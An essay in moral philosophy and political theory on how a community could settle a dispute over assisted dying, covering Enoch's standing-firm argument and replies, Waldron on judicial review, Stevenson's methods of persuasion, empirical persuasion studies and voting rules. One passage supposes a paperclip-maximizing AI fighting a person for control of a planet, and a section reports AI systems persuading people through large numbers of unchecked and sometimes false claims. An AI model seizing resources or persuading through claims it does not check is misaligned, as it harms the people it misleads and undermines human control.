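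- Two people are planning an experiment on animals, and one of the available methods would cause the animals serious pain. One person thinks that this doesn't matter morally. The other thinks it does, and she may insist on the painless method.

The third conflict seems to resemble the second more than the first. Enoch set out the argument in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and again in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). It runs roughly as follows:

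1. When people need to act together and only their preferences conflict, they should use an impartial procedure, and it is wrong for either to insist on getting her way. Enoch calls this principle Impartiality.
2. If moral judgements only report or express people's preferences and feelings, then moral conflicts are conflicts of preference.
3. So if moral judgements only do that, it is wrong to stand firm in a moral conflict.
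4. But in some moral conflicts it is permissible to stand firm.
5. So moral judgements do more than report or express preferences and feelings.

Enoch's argument works most easily against a crude subjectivism that treats disapproving of cruelty like preferring tennis to the cinema. He thinks it also works against expressivism and theories on which moral truths depend on human responses. He does not claim that it proves there are any moral truths. Error theorists can escape it because they agree that moral judgements are meant to describe objective facts, and they reject Impartiality along with every other moral principle.

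He also qualifies the argument heavily. Impartiality has exceptions, perhaps so many that it usually doesn't apply, and he has no general account of when it does. Standing firm is permissible only if the disagreement doesn't undermine a person's reasons for her view and insisting on that view would not have seriously bad consequences.

If the dispute over assisted dying were like the one over the film, the 99 could draw lots between K, T and W, or try each for a year in turn. Hardly any of them would think either method fair. If they took turns, a supporter of K who regards assisted dying as killing the innocent would have to accept it for two years in every three. A supporter of W would have to accept that whether a patient goes on suffering should depend on which year it is. Their reactions support the fourth step of Enoch's argument.

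However, they would get little practical help from it. In the bomb case, only the person who is right and has better grounds may stand firm, and each of the 99 thinks she is that person. If they all stand firm, K wins by default, because the ban is already the law.

### Whether preferences call for compromise

In *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, Kate Manne and David Sobel reject the first step, pointing out that conflicting preferences often put no pressure on anyone to compromise. If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. If you want more stars in the sky and I like it as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent about how many there are.

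Enoch could reply that the pressure arises only when people need to act together. Manne and Sobel find this plausible, but they think the need to cooperate is then what calls for compromise, and this need can arise in moral conflicts too. Suppose two people agree that saving a child matters most, and that they can save her only by acting together. If they disagree about which of two equally reliable rescues would be slightly better morally, and arguing has got them nowhere, surely they should toss a coin. Enoch could instead say that there is always pressure to compromise over preferences, but that stronger considerations often hide it. He has told Manne and Sobel that this is closer to his view. They see no evidence for it, and the example of the stars suggests that it is false.

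They also think Enoch's comparison is uneven, because he compares a true and well-supported belief with a preference that has nothing special in its favour. The case for tossing a coin is weaker if one friend knows what she wants from the afternoon and the other is confused about what he really wants.

Manne and Sobel suggest that what matters is how important it is for someone to get her way, whether the conflict is moral or not. They test this with pairs of cases in which the stakes are similar:

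| Conflict of preference | Moral conflict | Their verdict on both |
|---|---|---|
| Two friends choose between a film and tennis | Two volunteers disagree about whether it is better to help amateur film-makers or teach tennis to troubled youths | Compromise |
| Someone wants to torture a dog for fun, and agrees that it is wrong | Someone sees nothing wrong with causing dogs serious pain | The other person may stand firm |
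| Jill doesn't want shrimp in the meals she shares with Jack because she finds it disgusting | Jill doesn't want shrimp in their meals because she thinks eating it is wrong | Jill may refuse |

The shrimp cases are the most persuasive because Jack's and Jill's preferences are equally strong, so strength alone cannot explain why Jill gets her way. Manne and Sobel say she does because a veto over what we eat matters much more than getting to eat whatever we like.

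Enoch describes a case that he thinks importance cannot explain. The only two physicians in a town are both grieving, and neither wants to work. Each has something important at stake, but they should share the shifts. Manne and Sobel answer that looking after the patients is even more important. If the two were hospital clowns, both could perhaps stay at home.

Their principle would explain why the 99 don't want to draw lots, since everyone thinks the law on assisted dying is important. But it doesn't settle whose reasons matter more. A veto like Jill's would protect a patient who does not want to die and a doctor who does not want to help, and the 99 could give both of them one under any of the three laws. That still leaves the comparison that Scanlon's test didn't settle either, between a patient who wants help to die and a neighbour who fears pressure to ask for it. Manne and Sobel allow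 importance to be impersonal, so it can be important to spare a dog pain even if nobody present cares. They concede that a crude subjectivist, who recognises only what is important to somebody, may not be able to use their principle.

Another reply to the first step accepts that people should be impartial, but denies that impartiality requires compromise. On this view, a person acts impartially if she is ultimately moved by a desire for people's wellbeing that does not depend on who they are, or on arbitrary features such as their sex or skin colour. A supporter of W who wants relief for any suffering patient, including strangers and people she dislikes, is impartial even if she refuses to compromise, whereas someone who wants the law changed only so that he can inherit sooner is not. Even a subjectivist who thinks that moral judgements only report desires can give this reply. The 99 can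 use it to criticise selfish arguments, but a supporter of K who wants to protect every vulnerable patient is also impartial in this sense, so two impartial people can still be deadlocked.

### Whether moral attitudes are mere preferences

Neil Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, rejects the second step. An expressivist doesn't have to think that moral attitudes are like a taste for tennis. Sinclair describes a kind of attitude that he calls a serious negotiating concern:

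- It is a *concern* because it disposes a person to favour some actions over others.
- It is *serious* if she endorses it on reflection, resists losing it and regards it as very important.
- It is *negotiating* if she hopes that other people will come to share it and is disposed to engage with them to bring this about.

Some environmentalists care about wilderness in this way. Sinclair also imagines two nations that claim the same small island in the river between them. The island is central to both nations' histories. He thinks neither nation is obliged to stake the island on a coin toss, even if there is no moral fact about which has the better claim.

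Enoch anticipated this kind of reply and called it ad hoc. If expressivists say that moral attitudes are special because people may stand firm on them, they have only restated what they were supposed to explain. Sinclair answers that the difference is psychological and we can describe it without mentioning who may stand firm. He then needs a moral premise, that people need not lightly give up concerns that matter so much to them, but expressivists can hold moral views like anyone else. The premise gives a person's concerns no priority for being hers, since she can grant her opponent the same permission.

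In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, a review of Enoch's book, Gunnar Björnsson and Ragnar Francén Olinder give a different reason for distinguishing moral attitudes from other preferences. They suggest that to think an act right is already to think that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. The friend who insists on the film has not taken proper account of the other friend's preference. But a supporter of W believes that she has already weighed her neighbours' fears against the suffering of patients. If she then had to put her conclusion into a lottery with theirs, she would be counting their preferences twice. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think that expressivists and relativists can both say this, because the function of a moral attitude may be to help people cooperate when their preferences clash.

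Enoch's argument therefore succeeds against the crude view that moral convictions are preferences like any other. It does not refute a more careful form of anti-realism, and Manne and Sobel give good reason to doubt that even ordinary preferences always call for compromise.

Enoch and Sinclair still differ on who may stand firm. On Enoch's view, the person who objects to hurting the animals may do so because she is right. Sinclair thinks that both parties may if their concerns are serious enough, which seems too lenient towards someone deeply committed to cruelty. An expressivist can add that cruel concerns deserve no such respect, but this is another of her moral attitudes, which her opponent may not share. A realist who calls the same person mistaken, however, also relies on her own moral judgement, which he may not share either.

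Sinclair hopes a long deadlock will give people time to find something better, such as a painless experiment or joint ownership of the island. The 99 might use the time to improve palliative care. But a deadlock keeps the ban in place, and patients who are dying now cannot wait for it to end.

### Waldron on who should decide

Someone has to decide whether the law will be K, T or W, even if everyone is entitled to stand firm. Waldron (1992), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity*, argued that it makes no difference to this question whether there are moral facts. He was writing about judges who can strike down legislation because they think it violates people's rights. Imagine that three of the 99 sit on such a court, and that they overturn a vote for T. In the later version of the argument, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), his reasoning would go like this:

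1. If there are no moral facts, the three judges are imposing their own preferences on the other 96.
2. If there are moral facts, the judges are imposing their beliefs about those facts. But the other 96 have beliefs about them too.
3. Nobody has an account of how to tell which of two conflicting moral beliefs is more accurate.
4. So in either case it is arbitrary and undemocratic for the views of a few to override those of everyone else.

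Waldron used "arbitrary" mainly to mean that the judges' decision would lack legitimacy. Judges can be predictable and give careful reasons, and still have no good answer when other people ask why the view of three people should prevail. He favours leaving such questions to elected legislatures.

In *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory* (2019), the legal scholar Kyle Murray objects to the third step. Murray points out that realists have offered many accounts of how to tell true moral beliefs from false ones. A utilitarian realist, for example, would tell the 99 to find out which law produces the most happiness. So Waldron must mean that none of these accounts succeeds. But realists who defend them would deny this, so by claiming it Waldron would be taking sides in the debate he calls irrelevant.

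Waldron could answer that there may be moral facts, but we have no reliable way of finding them. Murray accepts that, strictly speaking, this would not rule out realism, but finds it hard to reconcile with Waldron's other work. In 1998 Waldron called himself an anti-realist, and in *Law and Disagreement* he wrote that surely some views about justice are true and others false.

Alternatively, Waldron could mean only that the people who disagree have no method they all accept. Murray thinks this would be self-defeating, because many people don't accept Waldron's argument either. That is a good objection if Waldron thinks a disputed belief cannot be justified, but a weaker one if he thinks a disputed belief, however well justified, does not by itself entitle a few people to overrule the rest. Realists and anti-realists could each accept or reject that principle.

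Murray also objects that Waldron's case against the judges depends on whether there are moral truths, a question Waldron sets aside. Some of Waldron's opponents say that a community should choose the procedure most likely to reach the right answers about people's rights. Waldron replies that this begs the question, because people disagree about which answers are right. If there are moral truths, his opponents can insist that one side may still be right and that a court may be better at finding out which. This response fails if there are no moral truths, because the court would have nothing to find. Murray, who is an anti-realist himself, concludes that Waldron would do better to reject realism openly. Even if there are no moral truths, the three judges might know more than the others about pain relief or the accuracy of doctors' predictions, but that would be a reason to ask their advice,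 not to let them make the final decision.

Dale Smith (2004) takes a middle position in *Making a Difference*. He thinks that some people who deny objective morality can consistently support judicial review and others cannot, depending on the details of their view. He also thinks that those who can may have to support it in different circumstances from realists. Waldron seems right that the existence of moral facts would not show who should decide, though it would affect which arguments about that are worth having.

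### What an anti-realist can say to an opponent

Waldron was concerned with people who share a legal system and mostly want to keep it. In one thought experiment, a person and an AI system without this common ground both come across an empty planet. The AI system is a "paperclip maximizer", whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The person wants to fill the planet with joy, love, beauty and understanding. Both would keep their goals even if they knew all the non-moral facts and had thought everything through. Neither is willing to divide the planet, trade or live side by side, so they fight.

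When someone who values joy fights a machine that values paperclips, a realist can say that one of them is fighting for what is really valuable. An anti-realist who thinks values depend on each agent's own considered attitudes cannot say this in the same sense. She can say that joy is good, and that it would still be good if she had wanted paperclips instead, as long as she uses "good" to pick out the things she actually values. But the machine could use the word in the same way for paperclips. If we set aside both sides' values and our own, the fight is no different from one between a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes staples.

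An anti-realist would normally point out an opponent's factual mistakes, show that his view conflicts with other things he cares about, or offer him a deal. The example rules out most of these responses, but the 99 can use all of them. A supporter of W can tell a supporter of K that he is wrong about palliative care, or that he already accepts a patient's right to refuse treatment. If none of this works, she can still call the ban cruel and campaign against it, but she cannot tell him that he has missed a moral fact that would hold whatever anyone felt.

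This may seem to leave out the authority behind moral demands. Suppose a group of men are beating a homeless man for fun, and a passer-by tells them to stop. She speaks as though she has the authority to demand it. She isn't advising them that they would regret the beating if they thought more clearly, or only telling them what she wants. It isn't obvious where an anti-realist thinks this authority comes from.

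Moral realism doesn't automatically give anyone the authority to command others either. If it were an objective fact that people should maximise pleasure, the passer-by could tell the men that they were failing to do so, but that wouldn't by itself give him the authority to command them. Someone who refuses chemotherapy may be making a terrible mistake by his own standards, but most people would still think the choice is his. So a supporter of K who is right about assisted dying still has to show that the community may stop a patient who wants it.

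An anti-realist might find authority in rules that people with very different values all have reason to uphold, because the rules let them pursue what they care about without destroying each other. The passer-by who tells the men to stop would then be speaking for more than her own preferences. These rules cannot help on the empty planet, where both sides refuse to cooperate. They are more promising for the 99, who have to keep living together and could all lose a great deal in a fight. But, like Holmes's conditions of social life, they would more easily justify a ban on beating people up than a choice between K, T and W.

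## Persuading: how it is done and how far it works

Even if the 99 have no common rule for choosing which law to adopt, they can still try to change each other's minds. Holmes thought nobody could argue a person out of a deep preference. Stevenson, also an anti-realist, thought people often do change each other's attitudes, and he described in detail how.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson divided the methods of resolving moral disagreement into two groups. Rational methods try to change a person's attitude by changing their beliefs, as a child stops wanting to touch a live coal once he believes that it will burn him. Non-rational methods work more directly on feelings, through word choice, tone of voice, metaphor or repetition. Stevenson meant only to describe how people argue, but his methods also suggest a procedure: start with the facts, and turn to other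 means if the facts don't settle the disagreement.

### Arguing from facts

Suppose two of the 99, Ruth and Omar, spend an evening arguing. Ruth supports K because she thinks that palliative care can relieve nearly all suffering near death and that it is always wrong to help someone die. Omar supports W because he thinks a person's own choice about death should decide the matter.

They begin by correcting each other's factual mistakes. Omar has records from a hospice where five of the last forty patients died in severe pain that the staff could not relieve. Ruth has a report from a pain clinic where a quarter of the patients whose suffering doctors had expected to last felt much better within a year. Ruth now thinks palliative care achieves less than she had supposed, and Omar has less faith in doctors' predictions.

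Omar and Ruth next trace the consequences of each law. Pointing out a consequence can persuade someone without contradicting anything they believed. In one of Stevenson's examples, a speaker attacks a tax bill by saying that it will burden the poor and make little difference to the rich. This could turn listeners against the bill even if they had never thought about it. Omar points out that under K some patients will travel abroad to die while they are still well enough to make the journey, and so will die sooner than they would have chosen. Ruth had not thought of this, and she dislikes it. She replies that W would cover people whose suffering is unbearable mainly because they are lonely or badly housed, which Omar dislikes.

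Then they look for inconsistencies in each other's views. Stevenson imagined someone who says it is always wrong to break a promise, until a friend reminds him of many broken promises that he doesn't mind. He has to deny that he doesn't mind them or qualify his rule. Omar asks Ruth whether a doctor does wrong by switching off a ventilator when the patient asks. She thinks not, so she can no longer say it is always wrong to help someone die. She now says it is wrong to give a patient the means to kill herself, but not to stop a treatment the patient doesn't want. Ruth asks Omar whether he would help a healthy man of 25 who wants to die because his wife has left him. Omar would not, so he doesn't really think that a person's choice settles everything.

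An inconsistency shows someone that she has to change one of her views, but not which one. Ruth could have kept her rule and concluded that doctors shouldn't switch off ventilators either.

Stevenson also listed reasons that concern motives, origins and authorities. A man's kindness to an elderly friend looks less admirable if he is after her money. Some people disapprove less of sex outside marriage when they reflect that the disapproval arose before reliable contraception. Omar makes this kind of argument when he says that the ban dates from a time when doctors could not keep a dying person alive for months. Ruth answers that there can be good reasons for a law today that its authors never thought of. She is right, but some listeners would still find Omar's point persuasive.

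### When the facts run out

By now Ruth and Omar may agree on everything evidence can show. Suppose they both expect that, over the next thirty years, W would spare six people a long and painful death and lead one person to ask to die because her family made her feel like a burden. Omar thinks this makes W the better law. Ruth thinks one such death is too many. Neither can name a further fact that would change their mind.

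Stevenson described two people who both know all the consequences of giving public money to the unemployed. They might still disagree because one is sympathetic and the other cold, or because one is poor and the other rich. He thought no rational method could settle such a disagreement, but the sympathetic person might still settle it by describing the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other came to see life differently. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this kind of persuasion, because he thought people's characters grow only through such contact with others.

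Omar could use three non-rational means, and Ruth could use the same ones against him:

- **Emotive wording.** Stevenson (1937), in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, compared "old maid" with "elderly spinster". Both phrases describe the same woman, but she will take the first as an insult. Ruth talks about "killing" and Omar about "help to die".
- **Example.** Omar describes the last month of his father's life. Ruth describes how a stranger told her disabled brother that he would be better off dead. Neither story adds much to the facts they already agree on, but each makes some of those facts harder to ignore.
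- **Persuasive definition.** This means giving a new description to a word that people already admire or dislike, so that their feelings move to something else. Omar says that real dignity is deciding for yourself how your life ends. Ruth says that true dignity is something a helpless patient never loses.

Stevenson noticed that "real" and "true" are often signs of a persuasive definition. He quoted a character in Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* who says that if you call imprisonment true freedom, people will be attracted to the prison. Someone can also keep what a word describes and change the feeling attached to it, as the philosopher Simon Blackburn did when he defended lust as a virtue rather than a sin.

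Stevenson thought that emotive language on its own rarely changes attitudes permanently, but that it can begin a change that other means then support. In his 1937 paper he wrote that reasons are much more essential to resolving a disagreement than the persuasive effect of the moral judgement itself.

At the end of the evening, Ruth still supports K and Omar still supports W. But Ruth no longer claims that palliative care makes assisted dying unnecessary, and Omar wants stricter checks than before. They also now know exactly what they disagree about.

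### Whether moral argument is just propaganda

Many philosophers thought Stevenson had left out something important. If the point of moral argument is to change attitudes, it is unclear why anyone should prefer a careful argument to a propaganda film that works better. The British philosopher R. M. Hare wrote *The Language of Morals* (1952) partly to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" that, according to the New World Encyclopedia, he saw Stevenson encouraging. Hare distinguished telling someone what to do from getting him to do it. If a neighbour asks Ruth how he should vote and she says he ought to vote for K, she has answered his question even if he ignores her. She could also get him to vote for K by frightening him, but that would not answer his question.

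Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that emotivism, the kind of expressivism Stevenson held, abolishes any real distinction between manipulating people and treating them as rational beings. To treat someone as rational is to offer her reasons and leave her to judge whether they are good ones. If moral words are only a means of influence, nobody can do that in a moral argument.

Stevenson distinguished rational from non-rational methods, but not in the way Hare and MacIntyre wanted. For him, a "reason" was any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. If Omar had made up the hospice records, his method would still have been rational in this sense. The non-rational methods also include both admirable and destructive persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples the repeated phrases in Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech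 and the talk the cult leader Jim Jones used to lead hundreds of followers to suicide.

Richard Brandt, a colleague of Stevenson's, made a similar point. Suppose that someone turns against public health care because his favourite club would expel him for supporting it. Brandt argued that Stevenson's theory treats this reason as being as relevant as any other, although everyone can see that it has no bearing on whether public health care is a good idea. Stevenson replied that he had only described what moves people. Calling a reason irrelevant, he said, means that it *ought* not to move them, and this is a further moral judgement, which he was free to make and expected most people to share.

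This reply allows Stevenson to condemn propaganda, but only by expressing an attitude against it. Later expressivists tried to say more about what makes one way of changing one's mind better than another. Allan Gibbard thinks that when people call a belief or feeling rational, they express their acceptance of norms that permit it. Blackburn thinks that someone who admits she might be wrong is admitting that she might change her view if she were better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. Ruth could therefore say that a neighbour who gave up K out of exhaustion had not improved his view, even if he came to agree with her about everything else.

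MacIntyre could answer that words like "improved" only express more attitudes. Expressivists would agree but deny that this makes the distinction unreal. A person can oppose manipulation, even when it would help their own side, without thinking that an objective moral law forbids it.

Moral realism doesn't protect anyone from propaganda. A realist who knew that K was right could still lie and bully people into voting for it. Her campaign would be wrong because of how it treated the voters, not because of where it led them. The philosopher Brand Blanshard nevertheless feared an international disaster if views like Stevenson's became generally accepted. Stevenson admitted that his theory gave no assurance that dictators would fail, but he thought that people with better ideals should fight for them with words like "right" and "wrong" rather than leave those words to their opponents.

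### A test for manipulation

The 99 can distinguish argument from manipulation without first agreeing about any of this, by asking whether a method would still work if the listener knew how it was meant to work. Stevenson's account of persuasive definition suggests this test. In his example, a speaker who cares more about imagination than book learning announces that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Stevenson thought this worked partly because the listeners didn't notice that anyone was influencing them.

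| What Omar might do | What he would have to admit | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Show Ruth the hospice records | "I hope these figures will change your mind" | Yes, if they are accurate |
| Ask her about ventilators | "I think two of your views conflict" | Yes, if they do |
| Describe his father's death | "I want you to feel how bad it was" | Probably |
| Say that real dignity means choosing | "I am using a word you admire to make you like my side" | Much less well |
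| Leave out patients who were glad they had waited | "I hid the cases that count against me" | No |
| Wait until she is exhausted | "I wanted you too tired to answer" | No |

Omar may have to ask Ruth about ventilators before he explains why, because she might otherwise adjust her answer to protect her rule. Withholding his reason at first doesn't make the question manipulative. That depends on whether she keeps her new view after she finds out what he was doing.

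A method of persuasion is manipulative if it would fail once the listener understood it, but a method that passes this test is not necessarily fair. A threat passes because it works only if the victim understands it, so the test detects hidden influence but not coercion. People may also overestimate their ability to resist a method they know about. For example, they may buy something because of an advertisement even though they know it is meant to persuade them.

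### Experiments on conversations and arguments

Stevenson relied on everyday examples. Researchers have since measured how much conversations and arguments change people's views, but rarely on a question as hard as assisted dying.

The best-known research on doorstep conversations began with a fraudulent study. In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that short conversations had lastingly increased support for same-sex marriage. *Science* retracted the paper after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped to expose problems with the data. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment and reported the results in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016).

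In one study, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters in South Florida. Some voters, chosen at random, had a conversation of about ten minutes in which the canvasser encouraged them to take the perspective of transgender people. The others talked about recycling, as the two researchers explained in Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). The first group showed less prejudice in later surveys, and the difference lasted for at least three months. It was larger than the change in Americans' attitudes towards gay and lesbian people between 1998 and 2012, according to Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes*. This amounted to a shift in about one voter in ten, according to PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016). The conversations also increased support for a law against discrimination.

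Kalla and Broockman followed this up in 2020 with three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In one of the experiments, on immigration, canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect, but when canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes improved for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which is roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 53rd percentile.

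These experiments give some support to Stevenson's view that people can influence each other where argument fails. But they mostly concern prejudice against a group, which may fade when someone imagines being a member of it. On assisted dying, imagination can move Ruth toward either side, because she can picture both a patient in pain and a patient whose children want her to die.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) tested whether arguments work better when they appeal to the listener's own values. Conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more favourable to military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people achieve equality. But when asked to write arguments to persuade the other side, most participants appealed to their own values.

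Omar made the same mistake when he talked to Ruth about choice. She cares most about protecting vulnerable people, so he could have argued that under K desperate patients end their lives in secret, where nobody checks whether a relative has pressured them. This argument is honest if he believes it, and he could tell her openly that it matters more to her than to him. But Feinberg and Willer measured opinions soon after people read the arguments, so their experiments don't show whether the changes lasted.

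Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) measured what students did as well as what they said. They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers also matched campus dining-card records to 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat ethics and stayed at 52% among the others.

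A later study of 730 students also found a fall in meat purchases after an ethics class. This is some of the best evidence that moral argument can change behaviour, but the effect was modest. Most of the students who had studied the arguments still didn't accept the conclusion, and few can have stopped eating meat. Students who sign up for a philosophy class may also be more willing than most people to follow an argument.

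### Persuasion by AI

In 2026 a much larger set of experiments compared human persuaders with AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. An earlier version first appeared in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems in these experiments had instructions to win people over, but AI systems can also help a group draft a statement that its members share.

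In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a position on British public policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. Other participants chatted with an AI about something unpolitical, and the researchers measured each kind of persuader by how much further it moved people than these neutral chats did:

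| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research, some practice, and a say in the topics | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two more sessions of four hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
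| AI systems | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers could win £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 debaters returned for coaching, where they could see how much each of their old conversations had shifted the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

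The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well.

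The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. If the 99 argued with such a system about assisted dying, they might change their minds because of figures nobody had checked, and then feel better informed. So although the AI relied on what Stevenson would call reasons, this method can do badly on the test for manipulation, because few people would be persuaded by 37 claims if they knew the speaker had chosen them without caring which were true.

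Just telling people that a message comes from an AI is probably not enough to protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce how persuasive they were. It would be more useful to tell people which claims are false.

These results seem to conflict with the doorstep experiments, where arguments alone had no effect. In 71% of conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and they were no more successful than those who relied on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention a recent study in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But the persuaders in their own experiments chose their methods themselves, which makes the comparison weaker than if the methods had been assigned at random. Facts may do more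 to change views about policy, and stories may do more to change feelings about a group of people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

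Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again asked 2,782 of the participants for their views on the policies. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This suggests that one conversation has little lasting effect, but nobody yet knows what happens to people who talk to a persuasive AI every week.

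It is also unclear how much of this applies to Ruth. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the debaters had picked policies they expected to argue for successfully. Ruth has known many of her neighbours for years, and thinks that giving someone the means to die is wrong in itself. She may trust Omar more than any machine, and no number of claims about hospices would answer her moral objection. Many of the other 98 probably hold weaker views, though, and could decide a close vote. If only one side could afford a persuasive AI, or if the company behind it decided which laws it would argue for, that side might win without having the better case.

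### Why success doesn't show that a view is right

If a method persuades people of true and false views equally well, its success is no evidence that a view is true. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which talking with an AI led people to give up conspiracy theories, and another in which it led people to adopt them. Someone who knew only that a listener had changed her mind could not tell whether she had given up a conspiracy theory or adopted one.

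Stevenson made a similar point about moral words with the example of a munitions maker who says that war is good. The man is trying to make people approve of war, not reporting that they do. If he found that few of them approved, he might insist all the more that war is good. Even if he persuaded everyone, war would be no less terrible.

How Omar persuades people can matter more than how many he persuades. If he wins over twenty neighbours by showing them accurate hospice records, and they have also heard Ruth's best replies, their agreement is some evidence that his factual claims survive criticism, but not that a person's choice should outweigh the risk of family pressure. If he wins over the same twenty by telling them that Ruth's friends enjoy watching people suffer, their agreement is evidence only of his skill at persuading.

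### How to tell that persuasion has failed

The 99 may think they have reached agreement when they haven't. The easiest failure to detect is people going back to their old views. If Omar persuades ten neighbours in March and eight of them support K again by September, he has changed little beyond what they said in March. The community could check by asking everyone again after a few months, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Some people who go back may still remember the arguments but have since heard a good reply.

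Persuasion also fails when people agree in public but still disagree in private. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the actors on about a third of the trials, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. They conformed even though the lines were easy to compare and the answer mattered little to anyone. Someone who thinks most of her neighbours consider K cruel has far more reason to keep quiet. If 70 of the 99 raise their hands for T at a meeting, but only 50 choose it in an anonymous poll, then at least 20 of them agreed only in public.

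Persuasion can also make a disagreement worse, because repeating an argument can drive people apart without changing anyone's mind. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues study moral conviction, the sense that one's view is a matter of fundamental right and wrong. In one experiment about torture, people with stronger moral convictions were less likely to go along with a group that disagreed with them. Such resistance can be admirable, as it was in people who held out against slavery. But in other studies, people also wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them on issues of moral conviction, even as neighbours or friends.

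Hardening differs from ordinary disagreement in how people respond to reasons. At first, Ruth could name facts that would make her reconsider, and she gave up her claim about palliative care when Omar showed her the records. If by the fifth evening she rejects every figure because it comes from him, and has begun to think that only a callous person could support W, her view has hardened and his arguments only convince her that he is callous.

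## Voting: how the choice of rule changes the result

When people like Ruth and Omar can no longer change each other's minds, the 99 can still vote. But first they have to choose who may vote, which options to list, and which rule turns the votes into a result. Each choice can change which law they get, even if nobody changes her mind about assisted dying.

### Who may vote

Suppose that 59 of the 99 prefer T to K, and the other 40 prefer K to T. If only the 99 vote, T beats K by 59 to 40. But thirty people in a nearby hamlet, which has its own law, share the community's only doctor. Twenty-five of them prefer K, because they don't want their doctor to help people die, and five prefer T. If the hamlet votes too, K beats T by 65 to 64.

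The result of a vote on whether to include the hamlet would depend on whether the hamlet could take part. If everyone votes in the way that helps their own side, the 99 will exclude the hamlet by 59 to 40, and the 129 will include it by 65 to 64. Another vote to decide which result counts would raise the same question again. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

So the 99 need some other way to decide who votes, and the usual proposals are moral principles. One is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This would include the hamlet, but also any stranger who might one day travel to the community to die, and for some decisions nearly everyone in the world. Another is that everyone the law can coerce should have a say. This would exclude the hamlet but include a foreigner who has lived in the community for years. People can disagree about these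 principles just as they disagree about assisted dying.

Most communities inherit an electorate from their history and rarely question it. That is good enough until someone with a serious claim contests it. Irish nationalists and unionists, for example, could both want a referendum on whether Ireland should be united and still disagree about whether to hold it across the whole island or only in the north.

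### Which options to list

Suppose the 99 agree that only they may vote. They rank the three laws like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | K | T | W |
| 35 | W | T | K |
| 24 | T | W | K |

T and W each beat K by 59 to 40 on a two-option ballot, so a chairwoman who favours W can make it win by leaving T off.

Adding an option can work just as well. Suppose the ballot lists K and T, and each person votes for one law. A supporter of K who expects to lose could propose adding W. Thirty-five people would then switch from T to W, and K would win with 40 votes. W would be a *spoiler*, an option that loses but changes which of the others wins. Letting any ten people propose an option would weaken the chairwoman's power, but it wouldn't prevent this, because W has plenty of sincere supporters who would propose it.

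### May's theorem

When there are only two options, there is a good argument for simple majority rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity.** It treats voters equally. If Ruth and Omar swapped ballots, the result would be the same.
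- **Neutrality.** It treats the options equally. If everyone who voted for K had voted for T, and the other way round, the result would be reversed.
- **Positive responsiveness.** Gaining a vote never hurts an option, and if there was a tie, the extra vote breaks it.

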